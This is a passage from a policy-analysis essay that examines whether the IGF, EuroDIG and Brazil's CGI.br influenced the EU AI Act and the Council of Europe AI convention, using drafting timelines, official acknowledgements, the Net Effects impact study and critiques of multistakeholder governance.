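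The dates are the place to start, because a recommendation can only affect a text that is still open.

| When | At the forum | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2018 | IGF, Paris: early peak in AI discussion | HLEG writing its guidelines | No decision yet on a legal instrument |
| June 2019 | EuroDIG, The Hague: plenary on emerging technologies and human rights | Guidelines out, no proposal | Foreign ministers have just backed work on a legal framework |
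| Nov 2019 | IGF, Berlin: Council of Europe presents its draft recommendation on algorithms | White Paper three months away | CAHAI two months old |
| 2020 | EuroDIG, online: workshop on AI against COVID-19 | Commission preparing its proposal | CAHAI preparing its feasibility study |
| June 2021 | EuroDIG, online: workshops on AI and data protection, and on bias | Proposal two months old | CAHAI writing its outline |
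| June 2022 | EuroDIG, Trieste: session on regulating AI | Council and Parliament working on amendments | Chair's first draft dates from the same month |
| Late 2022 | IGF, Addis Ababa: Messages suggest a policy network on AI | Council about to agree its position | Committee has comments on the first draft |
| June 2023 | EuroDIG, Tampere: workshops on language models and on the environment | Parliament has just adopted its amendments | Next draft two weeks away |
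| Oct 2023 | IGF, Kyoto: 27 AI sessions, Policy Network's first report | Two months of trilogue left | Five months of negotiation left |
| June 2024 | EuroDIG, Vilnius: session on the convention | Final | Final |
| Dec 2024, Nov 2025 | Policy Network's second and third reports | In force | Open for signature |

Going by the dates alone, the forums could have influenced the AI Act's basic choices only until April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal. After that, they could have affected the Act only through amendments. Most of the convention's basic choices stayed open until the chair's first draft of June 2022. The forums' 2023 output could have affected only the closing rounds, when negotiators mostly chose between versions already proposed. From June 2024, the forums could no longer have influenced either text. The Policy Network's last two reports came before the EU's amending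 law of 2026, but that law mainly postponed duties because the technical standards were late.

### AI on the IGF's programme

*Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the British government, has the best figures on what people discuss at the IGF. The researchers used software to find the main themes in 1,548 documents from 2016 to 2023, including nearly 1,000 workshop transcripts. AI hardly came up in 2016. It had an early peak in 2018, when participants mostly discussed how people develop and use AI, with some attention to jobs, education and ethics. Discussion of AI then declined, but in 2023 it was the third most popular theme.

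The IGF probably didn't put AI on the agenda of the institutions that later wrote the rules. When the forum met in Paris in November 2018, the Commission had already published an AI strategy and appointed the HLEG, and the OECD's expert group had held its first meeting. Caeiro and colleagues list AI among the subjects that the IGF took up "years before it entered mainstream awareness", which is fair if the comparison is with the general public, but lawmakers had started earlier than the IGF.

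The dip in attention to AI after 2018 is a bigger problem for the case that the IGF influenced the two texts. New ideas had the best chance of being adopted between 2019 and 2022, when the Commission wrote its proposal and the Council of Europe settled on a treaty. AI was a lesser subject at the IGF in those years, and the pandemic was one of the main subjects in 2020. Interest in AI returned with ChatGPT, when both texts already had most of their structure.

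The figure of 27 AI sessions in 2023 counts those in which the software found AI topics, and is not an official tally. It would be about 8% of the 355 sessions the Internet Governance Forum reported in Kyoto. But the software probably didn't cover all 355, since nearly 1,000 transcripts over eight years is only about 125 a year. The true share could be closer to a fifth. The same analysis found more sessions that mentioned disinformation, 34 that year, although some attendees nicknamed the meeting the "AI-GF". The AI sessions were prominent, and included a main session, two high-level panels, part of the track for members of parliament and the session on the Hiroshima Process.

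Discussion of AI kept growing after the two texts were finished. Digital Watch (2024) counted 1,136 mentions of AI or its governance in the transcripts from the opening day of the 2024 IGF in Riyadh.

### The Policy Network on AI

The IGF's most sustained work on AI takes place in its Policy Network, which meets online between the annual conferences. The idea came from the Messages of the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, which suggested that such a network "could be considered" to review how different AI principles were working in practice. The original purpose was therefore to review existing soft law, not to propose content for new binding rules.

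The Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence started in 2023. Anyone can join, and it aims to look at AI policy from the perspective of the Global South, which it considers under-represented in these debates. The IGF renews the network's mandate one year at a time and gives it no dedicated budget. The network's web page, *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence*, describes its job as producing concise recommendations to support policymakers and practitioners.

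The first report came out in Kyoto in October 2023 and covered how different countries' AI rules can work together, AI in relation to gender and race, and AI and the environment. The second, published in Riyadh in December 2024, covered liability, environmental sustainability, labour and, again, how countries' rules can work together.

Only the Kyoto report came early enough to affect either text. One of its subjects matches a change in the drafts, the return of the convention's separate article on health and the environment in December 2023, two months after the report. But the article had first appeared in January, before the network had published anything, and observers inside the CAI were already asking for such language with the EU's support, so its return can be explained without the report.

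The network's 2024 report presented liability as a way of holding people accountable for AI, but EU policy moved away from that position in 2025, when the Commission abandoned its AI liability bill.

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) has "Impact on Global AI Governance" in its subtitle, but it doesn't name a law or treaty article that the network changed. Its account of the network's first three years consists of discussions, two published reports, contributions to consultations and an active community. According to the brief, IGF policy networks have an impact by helping different groups discuss a subject and understand it in the same way, which then informs decisions made elsewhere.

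The network responded to UN consultations, commenting in February 2025 on plans for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in October on a draft for the twenty-year review that would settle the IGF's future. IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023) likewise reported that the outcomes of the Kyoto meeting would feed into the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement. The network was trying to influence soft law, so judging it by its effect on the AI Act holds it to a goal it didn't set itself.

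The members also recommended making the network permanent. With that status, they wrote, it would "move beyond serving as a discussion forum" and become a critical influence on global decisions about AI. This implies that they didn't think it was one yet. A body asking for permanent status and more resources has a strong reason to mention any law it helped write, so the lack of one in its own account is better evidence that it had no such role than the same omission from a government document would be.

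### The Council of Europe at EuroDIG

EuroDIG is much closer to one of the two drafting bodies. It began at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg and returned there for its 2025 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #22 Eurodig Inviting Global Stakeholders* (2025). The Council of Europe's staff have also run a large part of its AI programme:

- In 2019 Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible for the information society, co-moderated the plenary on emerging technologies. A colleague was the contact person for organising it.
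- In 2021 staff members moderated both workshops on AI, as the Council of Europe (2021) reported.
- In 2022 Kleijssen gave the keynote in the session on regulating AI and Schneider moderated the panel, according to the Council of Europe (2022).
- In 2023 Schneider moderated the workshop on language models, and Patrick Penninckx, who headed the information society department, led the one on environmental impact (the Council of Europe (2023)).

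Schneider held several roles at once. The Internet Governance Forum's biography, *Thomas Schneider*, describes him as a co-initiator of EuroDIG and president of its Support Association since 2012. Digital Watch's *Welcome speeches* still lists him as president at the 2026 meeting. According to RegHorizon's *Thomas Schneider*, he organised the 2017 IGF in Geneva for the Swiss government and co-chaired the forum's advisory group that year. He sat on the CAHAI's bureau from 2019 to 2021 before chairing the CAI.

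According to a biography the OECD published while he was chair, Schneider was also vice-chair of its Committee for Digital Economy Policy. This is the only one of his posts with a documented link to the treaty's wording, because the committee agreed the revised definition of an AI system that the CAI then adopted. Schneider did not necessarily bring the definition to the treaty, since most of the governments in Strasbourg had also approved it at the OECD. But the OECD post makes his connections hard to use as evidence of EuroDIG's influence, because an idea he brought to the treaty could have come from any of five bodies, or from the Swiss government that employs him.

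EuroDIG has no documented case comparable to that of the definition. The record mostly consists of officials telling the forums what they had already decided. At the 2019 plenary, Kleijssen announced that foreign ministers had marked the organisation's 70th birthday by instructing it to start work on a binding legal instrument on AI, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019). He may have overstated the instruction a little. The ministers' press release of 17 May, which was on the session's reading list, was headed "towards a legal framework", and the CAHAI's task was to examine whether one was feasible.

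Either way, the decision came before the debate, which did not clearly favour a treaty. According to the plenary's first Message, everyone, including companies, accepted some form of regulation, but "divides remain on the scope and bindingness". The stronger push for a binding text came from elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments. In 2020 the Assembly asked ministers to support a binding instrument and rejected soft law and self-regulation for AI, as reported in Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*.

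Once the negotiations had started, the officials' forum appearances looked a lot like outreach. The agenda of the CAI's September 2022 meeting, published by the Council of Europe, includes the chair's "Communication and Outreach Plan". A couple of months later, at the IGF in Addis Ababa, Schneider introduced a colleague who briefed participants on the organisation's AI work and remarked that it was running a series of events there "as always", according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Day 0 Event 27* (2022). In June 2024 the Council of Europe's digital governance adviser, Sofransky (2024), in *Discussion about the international digital governance processes and initiatives*, told IGF planners that the delegation had "conveyed several key messages" at EuroDIG, but didn't mention any that it had brought back.

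The Commission used EuroDIG in a similar way. Roberto Viola, who headed the department responsible for the AI Act, gave a keynote in June 2021, two months after the proposal came out. In the extracts printed in EuroDIG's *Messages 2021* (2021), he talked about broadband and asked the audience to help defend the EU's digital plans. The programme had a session on the EU's cybersecurity proposals and a workshop on regulating digital services, but no session named after the AI Act.

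A forum could have influenced the convention indirectly, through an earlier recommendation. *Human rights & AI wrongs* (Digital Watch, 2019) reports that Kleijssen presented a draft recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems at the IGF in Berlin in November 2019. Ministers adopted it in April 2020, and the convention's drafters later listed it among the texts they had taken into account. If a comment made in Berlin changed the recommendation, that change could have affected the convention. Testing this would mean comparing the draft with the adopted text and finding out who had asked for each change. Even a positive result would be limited evidence of influence on the convention, because its drafters didn't link the recommendation to any article.

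None of this rules out private influence. Schneider spent two decades in open forums and, at a summit in India in 2026, spoke of the "crucial role" of multistakeholder inclusion in the Council of Europe's AI work, according to the Council of Europe's *Thomas Schneider, former Vice-Chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. His experience may well have made him more willing to listen to observers. But the CAI still closed its drafting group to observers while Schneider, who was also president of a forum that anyone can attend, chaired the committee.

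### Three EuroDIG recommendations and the next drafts

EuroDIG's Messages are harder to compare with a law than the OECD's definition is. A reporter writes about three to five points per session, which should have the audience's rough consensus. EuroDIG's *Messages 2022* (2022) shows that the session on regulating AI shared a focus area that year with sessions on digital identity and an interplanetary internet. According to EuroDIG's *Agreeing on the Messages for Focus Area 4* (2022), the organisers allowed half an hour at the end of the day to agree on the Messages for each focus area. Wording that a group has to agree on that quickly tends to be general. The Messages then go to the global IGF, not to a parliament or ministry.

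Still, a few recommendations are specific enough to test.

**Sector-specific rules (2019).** Before the main programme in The Hague, the Council of Europe held an event on AI and discrimination. *AI as a risk to enhance discrimination* (2019), EuroDIG's page for the event, argues that uses of AI are "too varied for one set of rules" and that lawmakers should consider separate rules for each sector. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was one regulation for all sectors. It used areas such as education and employment to decide which systems are high-risk, but the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are the same for all of them. The Council of Europe, which had hosted the event, also wrote a single convention with common principles.

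The 2023 workshop on language models in Tampere concluded that regulation should be introduced gradually and rest on basic principles, because rules tied to particular technologies soon go out of date, according to EuroDIG's *Messages 2023* (2023). Six months later, the EU's negotiators agreed on a chapter for one particular technology, general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for the strictest duties. Such a threshold goes out of date about as quickly as anything in the law, so the Commission has the power to change it.

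The convention's next draft, dated 7 July, fits the recommendation, and Schneider, who prepared it, had moderated the workshop about two weeks earlier. But governments had already chosen this approach. Ministers had told the committee to write a framework convention with "general common principles", as the Council of Europe records in the Explanatory Report, and the January draft also consisted of general principles.

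The same workshop called for children's rights to be at the centre of regulation. The Commission's proposal had included a similar provision two years earlier, in 2021, requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider whether children were likely to use or be affected by them. A 2021 workshop likewise concluded that a focus on data was no longer enough to deal with AI, two months after the Commission had proposed a law that went well beyond data (EuroDIG's *New developments and prospects in data protection (with regard to AI)* (2021)).

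**Environmental impact over the life cycle (2023).** The other AI-related workshop in Tampere asked regulators to begin with better measurement and shared standards, and then to look at "the complete life cycle impact" of digital technologies. A senior Council of Europe official led the discussion, so this recommendation had as good a chance as any of reaching the treaty. But in the July draft, the chair removed the separate article on health and the environment.

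The July draft is not quite a fair test of EuroDIG's influence, because the chair based it on a first reading that ended before EuroDIG met. EuroDIG could have influenced the December draft, in which the article returned. As with the Policy Network's report, the objection is that the article had closer and more powerful supporters inside the committee.

On the EU side, Parliament's position would have required foundation models to be able to measure and log their energy use. Parliament adopted it on 14 June 2023, five days before EuroDIG opened in Tampere, so the participants there can't have inspired it, though they may have been thinking of it.

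The clearest example of a late proposal is the one in a 2024 EuroDIG Message that regulation should support watermarking and certificates of origin for online content. Participants were still commenting on the wording in July, according to the discussion EuroDIG archived. The Council had adopted the AI Act in May, and the Act already required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way.

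In Vilnius that June, participants also discussed the convention, a month after ministers adopted it (EuroDIG, *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights*, 2024). After adoption, people can still influence how governments apply a treaty, but not what it requires.

### Whom the official documents credit

The convention's drafters were fairly generous with acknowledgements. In paragraph 7 of the Explanatory Report they list the texts they took into account:

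- the Council of Europe's own declaration of 2019 on manipulative algorithms and its 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems
- resolutions and recommendations of its Parliamentary Assembly
- the OECD's AI Principles
- UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI
- the G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct
- the EU's AI Act

Paragraph 8 adds political declarations that inspired the negotiations. They come from the Council of Europe's 2023 summit in Reykjavík, the G7 leaders, and the two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, held in the last months of the negotiation. The drafters name neither the IGF nor EuroDIG in either list, although their chair had been discussing AI at both forums for years.

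Governments or parliamentarians adopted every one of the listed texts. If the drafters listed only texts of that kind, they would have left out EuroDIG's Messages and the Policy Network's reports whether or not the forums had influenced them. The HLEG's guidelines are also missing, although the AI Act credits them by name.

Schneider's position makes the omission somewhat more informative, because a chair who had helped to found EuroDIG and still presided over it would have had both the knowledge and a motive to mention it. In the earlier invented example, a forum with real influence had a 30% chance of being mentioned in the official record, and the lack of a mention lowered belief in its influence from 50% to 42%. If Schneider's double role raised that chance to 60%, the lack of a mention would lower belief to about 29%, which is a real drop but still leaves the question open.

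In the Commission's 2021 impact assessment and in recitals 7 and 27 of the Act, the EU credits particular provisions to the HLEG, Parliament, campaign groups, the Council of Europe and UNICEF, but none to the IGF or EuroDIG. A passing mention of either forum may still appear in the hundreds of pages of preparatory documents, but it would be weak evidence of influence unless it was tied to a specific provision.

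European Commission officials certainly used sources that the Act doesn't credit. One was the 2019 opinion of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the German government, according to the University of Vienna's *Regulierung als Innovationsmotor*. Recitals 7 and 27 don't mention the opinion, but the link was visible because Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the body, could compare its detailed published proposals with the European Commission's text. A EuroDIG Message of two or three sentences rarely has enough detail for such a comparison, so a forum could be uncredited because it had no influence or because its influence was too diffuse to cite.

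People describing AI governance tend to leave out the IGF, even at its own meetings. Kathleen Ziemann of the German development agency GIZ opened the main AI session of the 2025 IGF by naming some of the existing principles, processes and bodies, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2025). She listed the OECD, UNESCO, the AI Act, the G7, the G20, company commitments, declarations signed in Kigali and Hamburg, and the UN's Global Digital Compact. Nothing on the list came from the IGF, whose Policy Network had published two reports by then. But Ziemann also left out the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI.

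## Studies of the IGF's impact and the charge that it is symbolic

The IGF's absence from the official credits doesn't prove that it had no effect. Its defenders claim, roughly, that a forum might teach officials about a subject, or introduce them to people they later consult, years before anyone writes a draft. Their best evidence is *Net Effects*, the study by Caeiro and colleagues for the British government. Critics think such forums mostly give a consultative appearance to decisions that governments and companies make elsewhere.

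### The defenders' evidence

Caeiro and colleagues interviewed 48 people between October 2023 and February 2024 and used software to search 12 million words of IGF documents. They call an impact direct if they found strong evidence that the forum influenced a particular outcome, and indirect if the forum contributed but wider developments probably did too.

Their summary lists four direct impacts since the mid-2010s: more internet exchange points, the spread of community networks, the growth of national and regional IGFs, and the training of young leaders from developing countries. None is an AI law. AI comes up mainly as a subject the forum discussed early.

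An internet exchange point is a site where local networks pass traffic to one another directly, instead of paying to send it abroad and back. Africa had about 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023. Panels at the global IGF explained why exchanges mattered, and from 2012 regional meetings discussed who would pay for them. One regional organiser used the IGF process to apply for a grant and got it. National forums then brought competing network operators together with regulators, after which some countries changed or clarified their licensing rules.

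Unlike many claims about forums, this account identifies who acted at each step. An obvious rival explanation is that the African Union supported exchanges with money and technical help through its own programme, while operators had a growing commercial reason to build them. Caeiro and colleagues give totals for the continent and a map of the exchanges, but they don't show whether countries with an early national forum got an exchange sooner.

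Evidence of the IGF's influence is better for community networks, which are local networks that residents own and run, often where commercial providers see no profit. Since 2015 an IGF working group, the Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity, has collected experience with them and published a manual. When Brazil's telecoms regulator recognised community networks in 2020, it cited the manual in its announcement. This is the closest the IGF comes to the credit that the OECD received in the convention's Explanatory Report. The citation shows that the regulator knew the coalition's work and thought it worth naming, but not that the work changed the regulator's rules.

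The coalition had advantages that the IGF's Policy Network on AI lacked. It worked on one narrow subject for years, produced a practical manual, and had expertise that regulators needed. Community networks also attracted far less lobbying than large AI models did. The IGF can apparently influence regulation under such conditions, but the EU wrote the AI Act under very different ones.

The IGF's best-known indirect impact concerns the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Until 2016 the US government oversaw the system's central functions, a role that many other governments resented. In March 2014 it announced that it would give up this role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. Producing one took two years. Interviewees from governments, technical bodies and civil society told Caeiro and colleagues that the IGF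 had made agreement possible by letting people test ideas outside the official process. One called it the place "where the IANA Transition was socialised", using the technical name for the handover.

Such agreement across groups carries some weight. Caeiro and colleagues also note that the handover disappeared from the forum's annual report as soon as it was complete, and read this as a sign that everyone had accepted a result shaped largely at the IGF. But people would have stopped discussing the handover once it was over, whoever had brought it about.

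Some of the smaller claims have problems with dates:

- **Net neutrality in India.** Caeiro and colleagues link India's 2016 ban on Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave free access to selected websites, to IGF discussions. The session they cite as an example took place in 2018.
- **The Christchurch Call.** A Microsoft interviewee said that conversations at the IGF, particularly in Berlin, had shaped this pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content online. Governments launched it in May 2019, six months before the Berlin meeting, so those conversations can only have affected its later development.
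- **The African Union's cybersecurity treaty.** Young participants pressed their governments to join the Malabo Convention, which entered into force in June 2023. The treaty is binding, but their campaign concerned ratification of a text that was already final.

### What a rating of 4.3 out of 5 shows

Caeiro and colleagues asked interviewees to rate their agreement with a statement about policy impact on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.3. They conclude that experts generally agree that the IGF has delivered value across regions and stakeholder groups.

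The statement was much weaker than that. It began "I can think of at least one example" and referred to a useful policy impact in the respondent's region or group. The examples given as guidance included new regulatory solutions, but also cooperation between governments and companies, and access to knowledge or training, so someone who remembered one helpful workshop could honestly answer 5.

Only 70% of respondents agreed (a rating of 4 or 5) that they could think of even one example. Since the average was 4.3, most of the others must have been neutral rather than opposed. Still, the respondents had attended at least two IGFs or held leading positions in internet governance for years, so they were the people most likely to know of an example if there was one.

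Support for renewing the forum's mandate was higher, with 93% answering 4 or 5 and an average of 4.9. At least 23% of respondents therefore wanted the IGF to continue but did not agree that they could name a policy impact. They may value it for learning and contacts, which is a good reason to keep a forum but not evidence that it influences rules.

The choice of interviewees makes high ratings likely. Caeiro and colleagues wanted people who knew the subject, so they gave priority to those with leading roles in the IGF or the internet industry. Two of the 48 interviewees worked for the IGF's secretariat, and 29 of the 44 interviews took place at the Kyoto meeting. The selection rules largely excluded newcomers, who had made up more than half of participants in most recent years, and people who had tried the forum and stopped coming. The published list of interviewees includes officials from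 several governments but no member of a parliament.

Caeiro and colleagues asked what the world would lose without the IGF. This is the right counterfactual question, but they put it to people who had already chosen to attend. Several said they would have to go to more specialised meetings to learn the same things, which suggests that part of the IGF's effect would have happened without it, at greater expense. Caeiro and colleagues also asked everyone for success stories and built their case studies from the answers. This is a sensible way to find possible influence, but a poor way to estimate how often the forum has any.

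The sample is useful for studying AI rules because the interviewees included someone from the Council of Europe, someone from the OECD, two Swiss officials and two people from Access Now. All of these organisations and governments had a part in the processes behind the AI Act or the convention. If the IGF had influenced either text, some of the interviewees were well placed to know and had good reason to mention it. The study's main findings include no such effect. This evidence is modest, because the AI Act had only just been agreed, the treaty was still being negotiated, and officials might have hesitated to credit anyone publicly. It is still stronger evidence than the lack of a citation in an official text, because Caeiro and colleagues were looking for impact.

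Caeiro and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experts warned that concrete impact would be hard to demonstrate. They also recommend giving the forum's outcomes more political weight, because other institutions too often don't examine them properly. This recommendation suggests that the forum's results were not routinely shaping decisions.

### Reports written for the renewal decision

The DNS Research Federation (2024), a British non-profit organisation, says it published *Net Effects* in March 2024 to inform the UN's 2025 decision on renewing the IGF's mandate. In 2025, the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, published a report together. The IGF also published a booklet that year, *IGF Achievements and Impact (2005–2025)*.

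All three reports had the same purpose, and two came from organisations with a direct interest in the answer. ICANN and the Internet Society both depend on governments accepting that non-governmental bodies can run parts of the internet. The IGF secretariat was describing its own work, and was unlikely to include failures in a booklet called *Achievements and Impact*. The reports may still be accurate, and insiders often know things that outsiders can't find out. But because all three draw on the same community and its memories, they give much less support than three independent studies would.

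The complaint predates these reports. Before an earlier ten-year review, Musiani (2013) called the occasion a "self-praising feast" in the subtitle of *WSIS+10* and asked for a more realistic assessment. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, wrote that nobody had yet studied the IGF's impact empirically. *Net Effects* was a serious attempt to fill that gap, but it had no comparison group, which a more neutral client might have asked for.

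### The argument that forums lend legitimacy without sharing power

The political scientist Madeline Carr makes the most developed version of the charge. *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (Carr 2015) argues that multistakeholder internet governance mostly reinforces the power of those who set it up, meaning the US government and actors with similar interests. Carr draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that dominant groups rule partly through consent, by persuading others to see a particular arrangement as natural. Once people equate the multistakeholder model with freedom and openness, opposing the model looks like opposing those values.

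In this account, civil society groups have little power but an "important legitimising role". Their presence lets governments and companies present a decision as consultative without having to give way. As evidence, Carr cites a list of 44 tasks involved in running the internet, and civil society is the main actor in none of them. Campaigners at NETmundial, a large conference on internet governance in Brazil in 2014, made net neutrality a priority and felt they made no progress.

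The book chapter *The Myth of Multistakeholder Governance* makes a similar argument based on ICANN, the Internet Society and one other body. Lu, who heads a company that leases internet addresses, repeated the charge more angrily in a recent opinion piece, *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, writing, "Do not let a policy room become a legislature."

Most of these examples are bodies that make decisions or adopt texts. The IGF does neither, so its participants' attendance can't legitimize a decision by the forum. Lu's complaint that administrators treat attendance as a mandate doesn't apply to the IGF, because it has turned down a mandate for twenty years.

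But a government can use the forum's legitimacy to support its own decision. Japan's government did something close to this in Kyoto, when it presented the nearly finished Hiroshima principles to the IGF as open to a wide range of views. The Council of Europe similarly publicises observers' role in a treaty that governments mostly drafted behind closed doors. In both cases, participation lent legitimacy much as Carr describes. The charge resembles Metzinger's complaint about ethics washing, but Carr's argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

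*Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (Hofmann, 2016) suggests an answer to Carr. It describes the multistakeholder idea as a fiction, in the sense of a guiding story that people try to live up to, which therefore creates expectations and benchmarks. Those who claim to be inclusive give others a standard to hold them to. The observers in Strasbourg had such a standard in the committee's terms of reference, but governments still kept them out of the drafting group, so the standard gave them grounds for complaint but no remedy.

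### The argument that well-funded participants dominate

Opening a forum to everyone doesn't help people who can't afford to attend. Carr counted about 60 organisations at a civil society planning meeting for NETmundial and found that more than two-thirds came from Western countries or from Brazil, the host. An international chamber of commerce nominated five people for a coordinating committee, all Americans working for US companies. Raymond and DeNardis (2015) warn in *Multistakeholderism*, a comparison of five institutions, that companies can use the multistakeholder label to keep out newcomers or protect their market position.

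The IGF has some good answers to the charge that it is symbolic. The 2023 meeting in Kyoto drew 9,279 participants, many of them online, from 178 countries, and more than half of that year's advisory group members came from developing countries. An interviewee from Latin America told Caeiro and colleagues that one annual meeting covering every subject suits governments that can't send people to dozens of specialised ones. Without the IGF, a small ministry may not be able to attend any meeting on these subjects.

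But attendance figures are a poor measure of who is heard. The private sector was the largest group at Kyoto, for the first time in the eight years studied, and civil society's share had fallen since the pandemic. The panel on the Hiroshima Process had speakers from Google and Meta but none from a civil society group.

One interview in *Net Effects* supports the critics better than anything in their own articles. A representative of the Latin American internet industry called the IGF a good "containment box" for companies, because it lets them discuss issues such as content moderation and algorithmic transparency before regulators take them up. If that is accurate, the forum influences rules, partly by giving companies an early hearing. The best-prepared participants probably benefit most from the early discussion that defenders cite as a virtue.

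### The argument that governments decide elsewhere

Carr sees no significant sign that governments are giving up their power to decide. Raymond and DeNardis conclude that important parts of internet governance are "closer to industry self-regulation" than to the multistakeholder ideal. In *Where is the governance in Internet governance?*, van Eeten and Mueller (2013) argue that researchers have made matters worse by applying the name "internet governance" to a few formal global institutions.

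Raymond and DeNardis define multistakeholder governance as a common effort in which at least two kinds of actors share authority under procedural rules. ICANN meets the definition because its different members have formal powers. The IGF was not one of their five cases, and it would have trouble meeting the definition because its participants have no authority to share.

Hofmann's review of the literature reaches a similar conclusion. Participants never agreed on what would count as an outcome and judged the IGF mainly by its process. Hofmann concludes that the multistakeholder approach is "less a regulatory approach than an end in itself", and cites a survey of partnerships on sustainable development in which most neither produced new norms nor did much to improve the inclusion of marginalised groups. Hofmann also knows these processes first-hand, having taken part in them for many years.

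Defenders of the IGF accept that it does not make decisions. One interviewee told Caeiro and colleagues that it is "a decision-shaping forum" instead, and several said that it works because nothing is at stake. They said that people don't have to hedge their words when there is no document to negotiate, and that country delegations "come with their guard down". An industry participant described learning about Mexico's policy engagement from a chance 15-minute conversation with a Mexican senator on the stairs. Tews, an industry commentator, similarly argued in *The elephant in the room* that an outcome document would divide people whom the forum needs to keep talking.

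People are more open when they have nothing to lose, but what they say is also less reliable, because a delegate who is not bound by a remark does not need to clear it with the ministry that writes the country's negotiating position. Governments in Strasbourg also valued candour, and they closed the drafting group to get it because they meant to act on what they heard there. The IGF's main sessions are public and their transcripts are published, so the candid conversations must mostly take place in corridors. The forum may well have most of its influence through these conversations, but nobody keeps records of them.

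Epstein's (2013) *The Making of Institutions of Information Governance* offers a different defence, which doesn't depend on particular conversations. It treats the creation of the IGF as a case in which governments and others had to redefine who could legitimately take part in policy debates. According to Hofmann, Epstein also suggests that the forum made it normal to include non-state actors in intergovernmental processes. If so, the IGF might have helped observers get into the treaty talks without changing the treaty's text.

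It's hard to give the IGF much credit for this, however. Hofmann notes that employers and workers have sat beside governments in the International Labour Organization since 1919. The Council of Europe's committee also had its own reasons to hear from companies and campaigners. The IGF may have strengthened an existing practice of including groups outside government.

### Evidence that would count against each side

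The handover of the domain name system complicates both sides' arguments. Carr wrote before it was complete, when US oversight was one reason to think the multistakeholder model served American power. The US government gave up that oversight in 2016, which counts against the idea that governments never surrender anything to a multistakeholder process. Carr could answer that the United States set the conditions, approved the plan and passed control to an organisation whose model it had promoted from the beginning. Defenders of the IGF can use the case in their favour only if they show that the IGF, rather than ICANN's own meetings, changed the plan or made it acceptable.

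Carr's thesis is testable because it predicts that civil society has minimal influence where its aims conflict with American interests. Even one provision that campaigners obtained through an open forum against the wishes of the US government and large companies would contradict it. The AI convention doesn't provide such a counterexample, since its article on private companies moved towards the American position. Many small successes on subjects that powerful governments don't care about would not contradict the thesis, and community networks may be an example.

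The claim that the IGF shapes decisions is harder to test, because its defenders can always point to conversations that left no trace. Researchers could test it by asking the people who draft AI rules, rather than those who attend the forum, to list their sources. If the question didn't mention the IGF and hardly any drafters named it, the claim would look doubtful. A few unprompted mentions linked to particular clauses would support the claim better than another set of ratings.

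Researchers could also use the IGF's track for members of parliament, which has run at every annual meeting since 2019. They could compare the amendments that legislators proposed before and after attending with those of colleagues on the same committees who did not attend. The comparison needs the earlier amendments because legislators who choose to attend are probably already more interested in the subject. Such a study could check an account reported by Caeiro and colleagues, in which an interviewee traced Brazil's disinformation bill to parliamentarians who had attended the 2019 meeting, one of whom wrote it a year later.

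## Brazil's AI bill and its internet steering committee

Brazil is a good place to look for a multistakeholder forum's influence on an AI law. Its Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, from its Portuguese initials) is a permanent body with a legal basis and a steady income, and it helped write an earlier law. If it had little effect on Brazil's AI bill, there is less reason to expect much from forums without those advantages.

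### CGI.br and the internet law of 2014

The federal government created CGI.br in 1995, and a presidential decree of 2003 gave it its present form. Of its 21 members, nine represent the government, four business, four civil society and three the scientific community, and one is an independent internet expert. Organisations in each non-governmental sector elect their own representatives. The committee's technical arm, NIC.br, registers domain names ending in .br and funds the committee's work from registration fees. CGI.br sets the rules for those domain names, so it has a little more power than the IGF, but it can't make law.

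In February 2009 CGI.br adopted ten principles for governing and using the internet in Brazil. That October the Ministry of Justice opened an online consultation on a civil rights law for the internet, using the principles as one of its starting points. Participants debated general themes in one round and a draft in the next. The government sent a bill to Congress in 2011, and it became law in April 2014 as the Marco Civil da Internet.

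At least two of the principles have close counterparts in the law. CGI.br had written that only technical and ethical criteria could justify filtering or favouring traffic, and Article 9 requires network operators to treat all data packets alike. CGI.br had also written that action against illegal content should target those responsible, not the means of access, and Article 18 protects connection providers from liability for what others post. The principles predate the law, and the ministry knew them. But the law doesn't copy their wording, and campaigners in many countries wanted net neutrality at the time.

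The forum had even less to do with the bill's passage. Telecoms companies opposed the neutrality rule, and the bill was stuck in the Chamber of Deputies until 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. Rousseff then used a procedure that forces Congress to act on a bill.

CGI.br's influence is clear in Article 9 of the Marco Civil, which requires the president to consult it and the telecoms regulator before regulating exceptions to net neutrality. Neither the IGF nor EuroDIG has a similar role in any binding law.

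ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, cited the Marco Civil consultation as an example the Senate should follow in its work on AI. The institute's director, Ronaldo Lemos, had helped design that consultation, so the praise isn't disinterested, but the process for the AI bill did differ from it.

### The parliamentarians who went to Berlin

Caeiro and colleagues claim that the IGF itself influenced lawmaking in Brazil, linking the "fake news" bill to parliamentarians' visit to the forum's 2019 meeting in Berlin. Their only evidence is one civil society interviewee's recollection that the parliamentarians heard about the EU's future Digital Services Act there.

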